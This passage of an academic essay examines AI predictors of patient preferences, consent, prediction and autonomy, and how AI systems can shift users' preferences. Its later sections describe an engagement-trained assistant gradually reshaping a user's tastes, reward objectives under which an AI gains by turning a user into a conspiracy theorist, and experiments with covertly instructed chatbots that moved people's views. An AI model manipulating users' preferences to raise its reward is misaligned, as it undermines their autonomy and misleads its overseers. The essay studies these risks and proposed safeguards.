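The bioethicist Marco Annoni raises a more basic objection, which also applies to the retriever. According to Marchegiani, Annoni thinks that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than identifying her preferences correctly. She must have expressed them through "some specific act of self-determination", such as signing an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments she would accept. A remark in a chat shows an inclination, but she didn't make it to settle what her doctors should do.

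Marchegiani replies that some messages qualify, such as a long exchange in which someone concludes she wants to donate her organs. That seems right for a few messages, but people often reach firm conclusions in conversation that they wouldn't want anyone to enforce.

A better response to Annoni may be to give the patient a chance to act. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion from Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft an advance directive while the patient is still competent, which she could then correct and approve. By signing it, she would make the decision herself rather than leave others to act on a prediction. This might also help with the practical problem that most people never write a directive.

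But a draft works like a default, and busy people tend to accept defaults. Suppose 60 people in 100 would refuse artificial feeding if they wrote their own directive, but 80 would sign a draft refusing it. At least 20 would then have a directive that they wouldn't have written themselves. Sharadin's worry also applies, because rewarding a system whenever patients accept its drafts would give it an incentive to influence what they want.

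Ideally, the patient would answer the main questions before seeing the predictions. If her answer about feeding differs from the P4's prediction, her doctor can ask why. She may have misunderstood the question, or the P4 may have relied on a post she wrote at nineteen.

### Consent as an act and as a state of mind

Annoni's objection raises the question of what consent is. On one view, consent is an act that changes what other people may do, much as a promise changes what the promiser must do. A patient consents by signing, nodding or saying yes. On this view, even an accurate prediction that a patient would consent is not consent, just as a reliable prediction that someone will promise to repay a loan doesn't oblige him to repay it.

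On the other view, consent is a state of mind, such as being willing for the operation to go ahead. Signing a form only tells other people about it. A good prediction could then be evidence of consent, as a signature is, and perhaps better evidence than the signature of someone who hasn't read the form.

The second view seems to suit a P4 better, but Earp and colleagues don't want a P4 to forecast consent in either sense. They agree with another critic, Schwan, that it should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's values, even if she would have refused it out of irrational fear. In their example, a patient would have refused an intravenous drug because she was terrified of needles. They think that fear is no reason to withhold the drug now that she is unconscious. A perfect P4 would therefore sometimes recommend treatment that the patient would have refused. It would also score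 lower on the usual tests, which compare predictions with what people say they would choose.

### A competent person whose yes is 99% likely

Suppose our patient is awake and reading, and the adviser forecasts a 99% chance that she would agree to the operation if asked. She is about to be sedated for a scan, and the surgeon could save time by operating while she is asleep, without asking her.

If the hospital did this to 1,000 such patients, about 10 would have an operation they would have refused. Since the operation kills one in ten patients, one of those 10 would probably die.

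On the act view, none of the 1,000 has consented. The forecast is that about 990 would agree if someone asked them. This doesn't show that they have already consented on the state-of-mind view, because people can agree after ten minutes' thought to something that had never crossed their minds. If being ready to agree were already consent, we would all be constantly consenting to things we have never considered.

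Suppose that the patients have thought about the operation and that 990 of them privately want it. On the state-of-mind view, those 990 now consent. The hospital still has no excuse for the other 10, because it could have identified them by asking. A driver who pulls out without looking can't defend herself by saying that the road is clear 99% of the time. A better forecast would reduce the number of victims, but asking takes so little effort that relying on the forecast instead would hardly ever be reasonable.

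The forecast also has to specify what the patient would be agreeing to and what she would have read first. In the original example, her chance of accepting was 45% after m₁ and 80% after m₃. A hospital that acted on forecasts could choose whichever imaginary letter gave the highest figure, without ever having to send it. A patient who receives a one-sided letter can at least show it to her sister or ask what it leaves out, but she can't do either with a letter that exists only in a simulation.

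### A patient who can't answer

An unconscious patient can't perform an act of consent. She may still have values, but she isn't currently willing or unwilling to have this operation. So whether consent is an act or a state of mind, a prediction that she would consent isn't consent. Doctors need some other justification for treating her, such as her interests or the values she held. A prediction can help them act on those values, and a predictor that is right 75% of the time is better for this than a family that is right 68% of the time, if both are judged on the same cases.

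How confident the doctors should be depends on which mistake would be worse. Let p be the probability that S would refuse further feeding. If they stop it, there is a probability of 1 − p that they let someone die who wanted to live. If they continue, there is a probability of p that they keep someone alive against her wishes. Suppose the first mistake is k times as bad as the second. Stopping is then the better choice only if

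p > k / (k + 1).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p has to exceed 50%. If wrongly letting her die is four times as bad as the other mistake, p has to exceed 80%. The doctors can't work out from a system's overall accuracy whether S passes this threshold, because a predictor that is right about 70% of patients might assign a probability of 95% to its prediction for one patient and 55% to its prediction for another. The doctors can use these probabilities only if, like the adviser's forecasts, they match how often patients really would refuse.

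Acting on a prediction that someone would consent is justified only while nobody can ask them. If a patient will wake tomorrow and the operation can safely wait, her doctors should wait, even if the forecast gives a 99% chance that she would consent. A forecast also shouldn't override a decision she has already made. If she signed a clear refusal of blood transfusions and a P4 now gives a 90% chance that she would accept one, the prediction might prompt her doctors to check whether she meant the refusal to cover this situation. If she did, they should follow the refusal.

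### A patient who would refuse now and be grateful later

Suppose instead that the adviser forecasts a 95% chance that the patient will refuse the operation, and that 90% of survivors like her are glad to have had it. She hasn't consented on either view, because she won't say yes and isn't willing. Her later gratitude couldn't change that. It would show that she had come to approve of what the hospital did, but people can be grateful for things nobody had a right to do to them.

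The figure for gratitude also counts only survivors. If 100 patients have the operation, 10 die and about 81 of the 90 survivors are glad they had it, so about 19 die or regret it. Some of the 81 might have been just as glad to have avoided surgery, but the forecast doesn't measure that.

The hospital can still use the forecast by telling her about it. She can then weigh the claim that most survivors are glad they had the operation against her fear of dying, and ask how the hospital knows. If she still refuses, the surgeon shouldn't operate.

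In the needle case, what the surgeon may do depends on whether the patient can answer. He may reasonably disregard an unconscious patient's old fear of needles. If she is awake and competent and refuses because of that fear, he can offer numbing cream or a different form of the drug, but he can't inject her on the grounds that the refusal doesn't reflect her deeper values. Otherwise a hospital with a good enough model of people's values could overrule almost any patient.

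### Being asked when the answer is known

A hospital with a very reliable forecast can book the operating theatre, prepare the form, and speak first to the patients who are likely to have doubts, none of which requires consent. If the forecast were certain, no patient would ever have an operation she would have refused. Only the act view would then give a clear reason to ask her anyway, and it may seem fussy to insist on asking when everyone knows the answer.

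People sometimes act without asking because they know the other person would agree, and this causes no offence. You might borrow a close friend's ladder while she is out because you know she would say yes. But a ladder is easy to return, and years of borrowing things from each other may amount to a standing permission. She would be appalled if you sold her car without asking, even if you had correctly predicted that she would accept the price.

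Asking a patient also lets her set conditions. She might agree only if a particular surgeon operates, or if the operation waits until after her daughter's visit. A forecast that she would agree might not include these conditions. A sufficiently detailed one could, but the hospital would then be speaking for her as well as for itself, and deciding when its forecast was good enough to act on. If it relies on the forecast instead of asking her, she can't stop the operation by saying no, and she may learn about it only when she wakes up.

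Acting on the prediction also changes who is responsible if the operation goes badly. A patient who agreed to it took a risk that she knew about, but a hospital that operated without asking her, because it knew she would agree, took that risk for her.

A patient could reasonably prefer to be asked fewer questions. She might say, "Do any blood test you're sure I'd agree to, and tell me afterwards." The hospital could then rely on its forecasts for blood tests, because she has told it to and can change her mind. Her instructions would give the hospital permission, and it would need accurate forecasts to stay within them.

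Every guest at a wedding may be able to predict that the couple will say yes when the registrar asks, but the couple still have to answer to be married. Their answers matter because the wedding would stop if either of them said no. Similarly, if a hospital would cancel an operation on hearing a no, the patient's yes decides whether it goes ahead, even if an adviser predicted that yes weeks before.

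## Does being accurately predicted reduce autonomy by itself?

A patient's consent may still be valid when someone has predicted it, but it is less clear that she gave it autonomously. To isolate the effect of prediction, suppose an observer forecasts all her choices perfectly but never sends her a message, changes her options or tells anyone what it knows.

### The silent observer

The writer Sam Harris used a similar case in 2012 to argue that free will is an illusion. He imagined a perfect brain scanner that lets someone else report what you are about to think and do. As Nahmias (2015), in *Obama's BRAIN and Free Will*, recounts, Harris thought you would still feel free, but the scanner would expose that feeling as an illusion. A parallel argument about autonomy runs as follows:

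1. At nine o'clock the observer knows that the patient will accept the operation at noon.
2. So at nine it is already settled that she will accept.
3. So at noon she can't refuse.
4. Someone who can't refuse isn't governing her own life.

The observer's knowledge doesn't establish the third step. If the patient had been going to refuse, the observer would have forecast a refusal, so the forecast depends on her choice and doesn't fix it. To show that she can't refuse, we would have to add that earlier causes, such as the state of her brain, left her no alternative. Some philosophers think that choices with such causes can't be free, but the causes would exist whether or not anyone used them to make a forecast. A perfect forecast might therefore reveal that she lacks autonomy, but it couldn't remove her autonomy.

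People can be predictable because they act on their own values, so accurate prediction needn't be a sign of reduced autonomy. A close friend may know what you will order before you open the menu, because you have loved the same dish for years. The same friend knows that you won't steal the tip from the next table, and you wouldn't be more autonomous if there were some chance that you might steal it. If you chose your dinner by tossing a coin, your friend couldn't predict it, but the choice would be less your own.

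Your friend might be equally sure that an alcoholic at the next table will order another drink, though he has sworn not to. The two forecasts are equally accurate, so you can't tell from accuracy alone whether someone is acting on her values or against them.

People seem reluctant to see themselves as predictable. In *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier experiment in three studies totalling 1,031 participants. People who rated only their own lives generally called them less predictable than people who rated only someone else's. Among 47 Hong Kong students, for example, the average rating was 3.6 out of 7 for their own lives and 4.3 for someone else's. The researchers didn't find this difference when the same people rated both. The original experimenters had taken the difference as a sign that people credit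 themselves with more free will than others, but Chandrashekar and colleagues consider that link unclear.

### An observer who is ready to intervene

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a more threatening observer, Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him do it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for the act even though he couldn't have avoided it. If Frankfurt is right, the last step of the argument about the patient is doubtful too, because someone might have no alternative and still make her own choice.

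Critics have asked how Black knows what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the decision was already determined, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. The example is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks a free choice must be undetermined.

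Responsibility also isn't the same as autonomy. Suppose the hospital's adviser has an irresistible letter that it will send only if it forecasts that the patient will refuse. It forecasts that she will accept, so it sends nothing. Her acceptance has the same causes as it would have had without the adviser, and she can fairly call it her own. But she has lost the power to refuse. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, as a slave is unfree even under a kind master who leaves him alone. The letter gives the hospital that kind of power over her, which an observer that could only forecast her choices wouldn't have.

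### What people say about perfect prediction

Eddy Nahmias, a philosopher at Georgia State University, doubted that most people share Harris's reaction. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) reports three experiments that tested this. In the brain-scanning scenarios, a woman named Jill agrees to wear a brain-scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use the scans to predict all her decisions with 100% accuracy before she is aware of making them, including how she will vote and her attempts to trick them by changing her mind at the last second. Another experiment replaced the neuroscientists with mind-readers and had similar results.

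In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson give detailed figures for one version, based on the answers of 122 students. In a second version, which 166 people read, the scientists could also alter Jill's decisions without her knowledge, and they changed one of her two votes.

| What the scientists did | Did Jill vote of her own free will? | Was she responsible for her vote? |
|---|---|---|
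| Predicted her vote and had no power to change it | 91% said yes | 90% said yes |
| Could have changed her vote, but didn't | 74% said yes | 83% said yes |
| Changed her vote | 80% said no | 74% said no |

The scientists in the middle row resemble Frankfurt's observer, since they could have intervened but didn't. Most people still thought that Jill voted freely in this case, but fewer did than when the scientists could only predict her vote.

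Nahmias and Thompson think people deny free will when they believe a person's reasons played no part in causing her action. When the scientists predicted what Jill did, 21% of participants agreed that her reasons had no effect, compared with 59% when the scientists altered her decision. Jill had also agreed to wear the cap, which might make people more relaxed about the predictions, whereas our patient never agreed to let anyone forecast her choices.

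Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015) doubt that participants really imagined perfect prediction. In *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, they reran the two scenarios and analysed 102 people's answers. The basic result held up. When the scientists only predicted Jill's vote, 94% said she chose freely, and when they altered it, everyone said she didn't. But among those who thought the predicted vote was free, 69% also said she could have voted for someone else after the brain activity that predicted her vote, and 84% said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her decision.

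These answers don't quite prove that people rejected the scenario, because "could have" may mean only that she would have voted differently if her reasons had been different. A later experiment therefore used a simpler choice, pressing a button with the left or right hand. Participants rated how much they agreed that someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the other hand. Those who read the prediction version averaged 5.2 on a seven-point scale, so many of them seem to have imagined that the prediction could fail.

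Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, describe the same difficulty in research on a different story. Twenty years before Jeremy is born, a supercomputer works out that he will rob a bank. In the original study, participants had to assume that Jeremy didn't know about the prediction, and 83% blamed him for the robbery. When another team tested stories of this kind, 79% of participants said that a person in Jeremy's position acts freely, but only 27% both said this and rated his chance of doing anything else as zero.

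These surveys are therefore weak evidence about what people think of perfect prediction. They may be better evidence about what people think of the forecasts a hospital could have, since any real forecast has some chance of error. Nahmias (2015) reports in *Scientific American* that scientists who used brain scans to predict a simple choice did only about 10% better than a coin toss. Both survey teams found that people distinguish sharply between predicting a choice and altering it. Most people could be mistaken about free will, but anyone whose account of autonomy ignores this distinction would have to explain why.

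### Telling someone what she will do

The silent observer's forecasts can't affect the patient, because she never hears them. If she did hear one, she could take it into account, and it might change what she does.

In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink distinguishes between describing what happens in someone's mind from the inside, as a succession of thoughts and feelings, and from the outside, as a succession of brain states. In the 1960s the brain scientist Donald MacKay argued that an outsider's forecast can be correct without being binding on the person it is about.

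Suppose a scientist has a complete description of the patient's brain and works out from it that she will accept at noon. Believing something changes the brain, so if she believed the description, it would no longer be accurate. The scientist could instead write a description that would become accurate if she believed it, but it would be inaccurate if she didn't, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that before she decides, there is no forecast that she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve.

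MacKay's argument works best for complete descriptions of a brain. The prediction "she will accept the operation" is much less specific, and if the patient has firmly made up her mind, it may be true whether she believes it or not. The argument also doesn't rule out a forecast that is kept from her, since everyone else would be right to believe it. But the argument helps explain why she can't simply look up her decision instead of making it. If she is still undecided, reading "you will accept" doesn't tell her whether accepting is a good idea.

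In 1968 the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a forecast that stays true even when its subject reads it. In his example, he finds an old library book that describes his whole life, including the afternoon on which he finds it. He decides to prove the book wrong by not reading a certain sentence at the time it says he will. He closes the book, gets lost in memories, gets the time wrong, then reopens it and reads that sentence at the predicted minute. Whoever wrote such a "book of life" would have to know how reading each entry would affect him, and include only entries that would still come true after he read them.

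### Public forecasts that come true

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed mathematically that a public forecast can often be correct even though people react to it.

Suppose a forecaster announces that a proportion x of voters will turn out, and the proportion who then vote is

f(x) = 0.8 − 0.5x.

The more people they expect to vote, the less they bother to vote themselves. Without any announcement, suppose that 60% would vote.

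| Announced turnout | Actual turnout |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 55% | 52.5% |
| 53.3% | 53.3% |

If the forecaster announces 60%, which would have been correct if kept private, only 50% vote. An announced forecast x is correct only if x = 0.8 − 0.5x, so x = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. This value is called a fixed point of f, because f returns the same number it is given.

If turnout changes smoothly with the announcement, there is always at least one fixed point, where the announced and actual figures are equal. This is because turnout can't be lower than an announced 0% or higher than an announced 100%, so the two figures must match somewhere in that range. But a correct announcement can still do harm. Announcing 53.3% keeps almost seven voters in 100 at home.

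There may also be several fixed points. Suppose hospital workers are considering a strike, and each is more willing to join if she expects others to.

| Announced share of workers who will strike | Share who then strike |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 70% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% |

The forecaster can truthfully announce 20%, 50% or 80%. If he announces 20%, the strike will probably collapse, and if he announces 80%, it may close the hospital. Whichever figure he publishes will come true, so he has to choose between them on some basis other than accuracy. A manager who paid for the forecast could get the smaller strike without asking him to publish anything false. If developers rewarded an AI system only for accurate public forecasts, the reward would not favor the outcome that the workers would have chosen without a forecast.

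### When no announced forecast can be right

Suppose someone tells the patient what she is going to do, and her yes-or-no decision depends only on what she hears. Because the decision has no intermediate values, there may be no fixed point, meaning no prediction that stays true once she hears it.

| Kind of patient | If told she will accept | If told she will refuse | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
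| Settled on surgery | Accepts | Accepts | "You will accept" |
| Settled against surgery | Refuses | Refuses | "You will refuse" |
| Suggestible | Accepts | Refuses | Both |
| Contrary | Refuses | Accepts | Neither |

The contrary patient does the opposite of whatever she is told she will do, so no one can tell her a correct prediction. But an observer who knows which prediction she will hear can still write down the correct one and keep it hidden from her.

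Giving her a probability instead sometimes helps. If her chance of accepting falls steadily from 100% when she hears "0%" to 0% when she hears "100%", then "50%" is a correct forecast. But if she always accepts on hearing 50% or less and always refuses on hearing a higher figure, every forecast is wrong, because her chance of accepting is 100% after any forecast up to 50% and 0% after any higher one.

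The contrary patient defeats every forecast she hears, but this doesn't show that she is the freest of the four, because a simple machine could do the same. Inarimori and colleagues mention a robot that is bound to do the opposite of whatever you predict, and hardly anyone would call it autonomous for that reason. The contrary patient is also very easy to steer. A hospital that wants her to have the operation only has to tell her that she will refuse. The two settled patients can't be steered this way, although their answers are the easiest to predict.

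In a preprint, Takács uses a related paradox, which goes back to Karl Popper and MacKay, to argue that an omniscient predictor can't exist, because a predictor that is part of the world would have to predict itself. A hospital that forecasts one woman's answer without disclosing the forecast doesn't have to predict itself.

### Wrongs that leave her choice alone

Even if silent prediction leaves the patient's autonomy intact, she may have good reason to object to it. One reason is privacy. Suppose the observer works out from her messages and spending that she plans to leave her husband, which she hasn't told anyone. It then predicts that she will refuse surgery because she doesn't want to spend six weeks recovering in his care. Your friend learned what you like to eat from dinners you chose to share, but the patient never chose to share her plan. Even if she never finds out and acts no differently,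 the observer has taken away her decision about who should know.

An observer could hardly forecast all her choices without knowing things of this kind, so perfect prediction would probably always reduce her privacy. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that data-protection law protects people much less from what companies infer about them than from misuse of the data they supply. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences".

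Acting on a forecast can also wrong the person it describes, even if no one tries to influence her. Suppose a hospital stops offering an operation to patients who are 95% likely to refuse it. Among 1,000 such patients, about 50 would have accepted, and they will never hear of it. The hospital is also unlikely to discover its mistake, because it never learns what these patients would have chosen.

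The other 950 lose something too. A nurse might prefer staying on the ward to being promoted. If her manager predicts that she would decline a promotion and offers the job to someone else, she ends up in the post she wanted. But like a patient whom nobody asks, she has lost the chance to set conditions, such as different hours, or to change her mind, and she never learns that her manager thought well of her.

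Another complaint is about how the people with the forecasts come to see the person they predict. In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes. When we engage with people as participants, we argue with them, resent their insults and feel grateful for their kindness. We take the objective attitude when we see someone as a problem to manage, treat or avoid. We may be very gentle toward them, but we don't really quarrel or reason with them.

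Strawson didn't think a proof of determinism would or should make us give up the participant attitude. By the same reasoning, a perfect forecast needn't do so. Your friend can know exactly what you will say about politics and still argue with you about it. But forecasts do make the objective attitude more tempting, since managing someone is easier when you know how she will react. Nahmias similarly worries that claiming free will is an illusion may encourage us to see people as mechanisms in need of repair.

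Strawson also accepted that we sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, for example to relieve the strain of dealing with them. A surgeon might reasonably look at a forecast before a difficult conversation, just as he would look at the patient's notes. If the forecast is that she will refuse, he can ask her why and should be prepared to hear a reason that changes his mind about the operation.

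## Whose preferences are they after long AI influence?

The hospital's letter about survivors and their gardens works on the patient because she loves gardening. Suppose she loves it because of an AI. Ten years ago she sang in a choir and found gardening dull. Then she began asking an assistant on her phone each morning how to spend her free time. The company that made it had trained it to keep people talking, and gardeners ask far more questions than singers. Nobody at the company cared whether she gardened. The assistant mentioned a plant sale one week and left out a rehearsal the next. Each suggestion was harmless, and she enjoyed most of what she tried. Now she gardens every day and hasn't sung for years.

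Philosophers call a preference *authentic* if it counts as the person's own. They disagree about whether that depends on how the preference fits with the rest of her mind, how she came to have it, or the circumstances she lives in.

### Accounts of authentic preference

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on their desires about it. An unwilling addict wants heroin but also wants to be rid of the craving, so the craving isn't fully his own. The gardener passes this test easily because she is glad that she loves gardening. But the assistant had ten years to influence that gladness too, just as a hospital's letter can influence whether a patient later approves of the letter. Frankfurt accepted this because he thought it didn't matter how someone comes to identify with a desire. Gerald Dworkin, writing in the 1970s, required people to reach their approval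 independently, without manipulation or deception. To apply his version, we would first have to decide whether the assistant manipulated the gardener.

Alfred Mele's 1995 case of two philosophers, Ann and Beth, is hard for Frankfurt to answer. Ann has become devoted to her work through years of her own choices. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann, so he has brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up wholeheartedly committed to her work, and nothing in her present state of mind distinguishes her from Ann. Most readers think that only Ann's devotion is her own. According to Mele, Beth's isn't because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her mental life and gave her values that she has no practical way to get rid of.

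The assistant seems to have bypassed much less. The gardener tried things, thought about them and kept what she liked, and she could have gone back to the choir in any month. But the change was spread over 3,650 mornings, so it was too small on any one day for her to notice and think about. When influence is slow, people have more chances to resist it but are less likely to realise that they might want to.

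John Christman's test is whether a person would feel alienated from a preference if she reflected on how she came to have it. Alienation involves wanting to disown the preference, so it is stronger than mild regret. Her reflection also mustn't be a product of whatever distorted her judgement. Suppose someone showed the gardener her history with the assistant. She might be horrified or unbothered. Since she can't read ten years of conversations, her reaction could depend on which accurate summary she saw, just as a patient's could when the hospital disclosed how it chose her letter. An easy-going person would also pass the test more often than a proud one with the same history.

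Jon Elster described another way preferences can go wrong. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called preferences like this adaptive, because people unconsciously adjust them to what they can get. He distinguished them from preferences that people deliberately cultivate, as when a runner with ruined knees sets out to enjoy swimming. If the assistant stopped mentioning concerts, the gardener may have decided singing was dull because she thought there was nowhere left to sing. We could test this by telling her about a choir in the next street. If she joined at once, her indifference was probably adaptive. If she didn't, that explanation is less likely, but the assistant may have changed her taste in some other way.

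On relational accounts, autonomy depends partly on a person's dealings with others. Marina Oshana holds that people aren't autonomous if someone else has too much control over their circumstances, even if they are content. Andrea Westlund asks whether someone is ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. On Westlund's view, the gardener is more autonomous if she can tell her sister why she gave up singing than if she can only repeat what the assistant told her. On Oshana's view, her autonomy depends partly on whether she could manage without the assistant and whether the company could start steering her elsewhere tomorrow. These are good questions about her life now, but she could be free of the company today and still have a taste that it gave her.

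### How AI influence differs from upbringing

All preferences come partly from outside the person. The gardener may have started singing only because her mother's church needed sopranos, but we would still call her love of singing her own. If the assistant's influence is more troubling than her mother's, we should be able to say why.

A single system chose all the suggestions, whereas a child hears from parents, teachers, friends and advertisers, who want different things. But a strict mother can also dominate a childhood, so the difference is one of degree. The influence also doesn't require anyone to have a plan. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, describe manipulation by systems that maximise engagement as emergent, more like collective action than one person's scheme. Fashion also influences people without anyone planning it. If millions of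 people used the same assistant, it could move them all in one direction. That would be bad for choirs, but it wouldn't make this woman's taste any less her own.

The assistant also had a measurable target, minutes of conversation, which is a poor measure of the gardener's good. Measurement isn't objectionable in itself, since a physiotherapist measures how far a patient can bend her knee. The gardener's satisfaction a year later would be a better measure, but the company would then be rewarding the assistant for making her easy to satisfy.

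In an extreme form, continuous feedback could stop a person's own inclinations from affecting what she ends up liking, though milder feedback seems to differ only in degree from an attentive parent noticing what works. Suppose a parent encourages piano playing with a steady push that adds 3 points a year to how much a child likes it. A child whose own inclinations pull the other way by 1 point a year will like it 20 points more after ten years, while a child who pulls back by 4 points a year will like it 10 points less. Now suppose a system measures each child's resistance and always pushes 2 points a year harder than that. Both children end up liking the piano 20 points more, and their own inclinations affect only how hard the system has to push. No existing assistant has anything like this control, but the closer one came to it, the weaker the comparison with upbringing would be.

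People need other influences to compare an AI's influence with. Partly for this reason, we worry about children raised in isolated sects, even when their parents love them. An assistant is less worrying if its user still has a sister who asks why she gave up singing, but more worrying if the assistant also decides which of the sister's messages she sees.

The comparison with upbringing is also misleading because a child has to get her first values from somewhere. The gardener was an adult who already had values and could have used them to judge the change if she had noticed it. Marriage may be a closer comparison, since couples often change each other's tastes over ten years. But in a marriage the influence is mutual, whereas the gardener's tastes affected the assistant mainly by showing it what would keep her talking.

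### When an AI can change what counts as success

An assistant that can change its user's preferences can also change how she will judge its advice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In most AI training, engineers treat a person's preferences as a fixed function R, which scores each action. Carroll and colleagues instead write R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, and let the AI's actions change θ. They then have to decide which version of the person should score the AI's actions.

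In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist from the next step on, but he turns back if the AI later does nothing.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give the AI. Here are the scores over three days, with each step lasting a day and Bob starting as his ordinary self.

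| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Do nothing | Show theories daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is each day | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the AI | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is each day, but the AI mustn't alter his natural development | 30 | Forbidden |
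| Myopic reward | Bob as he is today, ignoring the future | 10 | −100 |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designers choose | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Allowed | Forbidden |

Real-time reward favours converting Bob because he objects only on the first day. Over ten years of daily use, doing nothing would score 36,500 and converting him would score 364,800. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simple class of cases, if a person would give higher scores on average after being influenced, this objective always rewards the influence over a long enough period.

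Final reward is worse, because it also ignores the first day's objection. Yet these two objectives are the closest to common practice. Recommender systems that maximise long-term engagement resemble the real-time objective. Training chatbots on people's ratings resembles final reward, since people rate an answer after it has affected them.

The initial-reward objective protects Bob only because the AI met him before he became a conspiracy theorist. If he were already one, the AI would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever changed his mind. The objective can also push people away from their starting preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI serving his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he became. The natural-shifts objective has the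 same result, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition.

A myopic AI, which optimizes only for immediate results, can still do harm. For example, it can show people clickbait that they enjoy at first but that later makes them distrust the site. Optimizing for one privileged version of Bob's preferences works if the designers choose the right version, but they still need a way to decide which version that is.

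The constrained objective and ParetoUD are the safest, but they may forbid too much. Carroll and colleagues show this with an AI personal trainer. While Diana is tired, she doesn't want the AI to nudge her to exercise, but once she has energy she favours nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so ParetoUD forbids the AI to nudge her, and no rule based only on the scores could allow it to nudge Diana without also allowing it to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that nudging her is clearly right, since it may be paternalistic, but many people would see a difference between the two cases that isn't reflected in the scores.

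The scores also leave out what Bob and Diana think about changing, because the functions R_θ rate only the AI's actions, not the move from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding ratings of these changes might help capture autonomy. That would bring Frankfurt's higher-order desires into the model, but an AI could influence those too.

### Penalising shifts from a baseline

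An earlier proposal was to penalise an AI for changing people's preferences, instead of choosing one version of the person to serve. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use records of what people clicked on to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then train it to maximise the sum of three scores for the items people choose:

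- their value by the person's current preferences
- their value by the preferences she started with
- their value by the preferences she would have developed if the recommender had shown her items at random

A recommender can no longer do well just by changing what people like, because the last two scores don't change when their preferences do.

| Valued by | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
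|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the value, judged by current preferences, by about 30%. Without it, the simulated users came to like items that were worthless by their original standards. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender could benefit from shifting preferences, and real people behave less neatly than simulated users.

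Using people's starting preferences as the baseline penalises every change, including those that come from growing up. The random recommender baseline stands in for how people would develop if they could see everything on offer and choose freely. That would be a better baseline, but nobody can collect data on it, and a stream of random items affects people too.

Suppose the gardener's liking for gardening rose from 20 to 80 over the ten years. It might have reached 50 without the assistant, because she retired and moved to a house with a lawn, and 35 with random suggestions. The assistant's influence is then 60 points measured from where she started, 30 measured against having no assistant, or 45 measured against random suggestions. The 30-point figure seems the fairest but is the hardest to estimate. Over ten years, a different hobby would have brought her different friends, who would have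 influenced her too. And if nearly everyone used such an assistant, researchers would have few people without one to compare her with.

### Evidence that AI tools shift views

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who used the assistant were twice as likely as those writing alone to produce a paragraph supporting the side it favoured. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view. The researchers surveyed participants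 soon after they wrote, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new opinions lasted.

Two later experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, confirmed the basic result. The preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026.

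A small Hong Kong study followed people for longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 participants to rate, from 1 to 9, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to push their ratings towards the other side of the scale.

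| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgements | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgements | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

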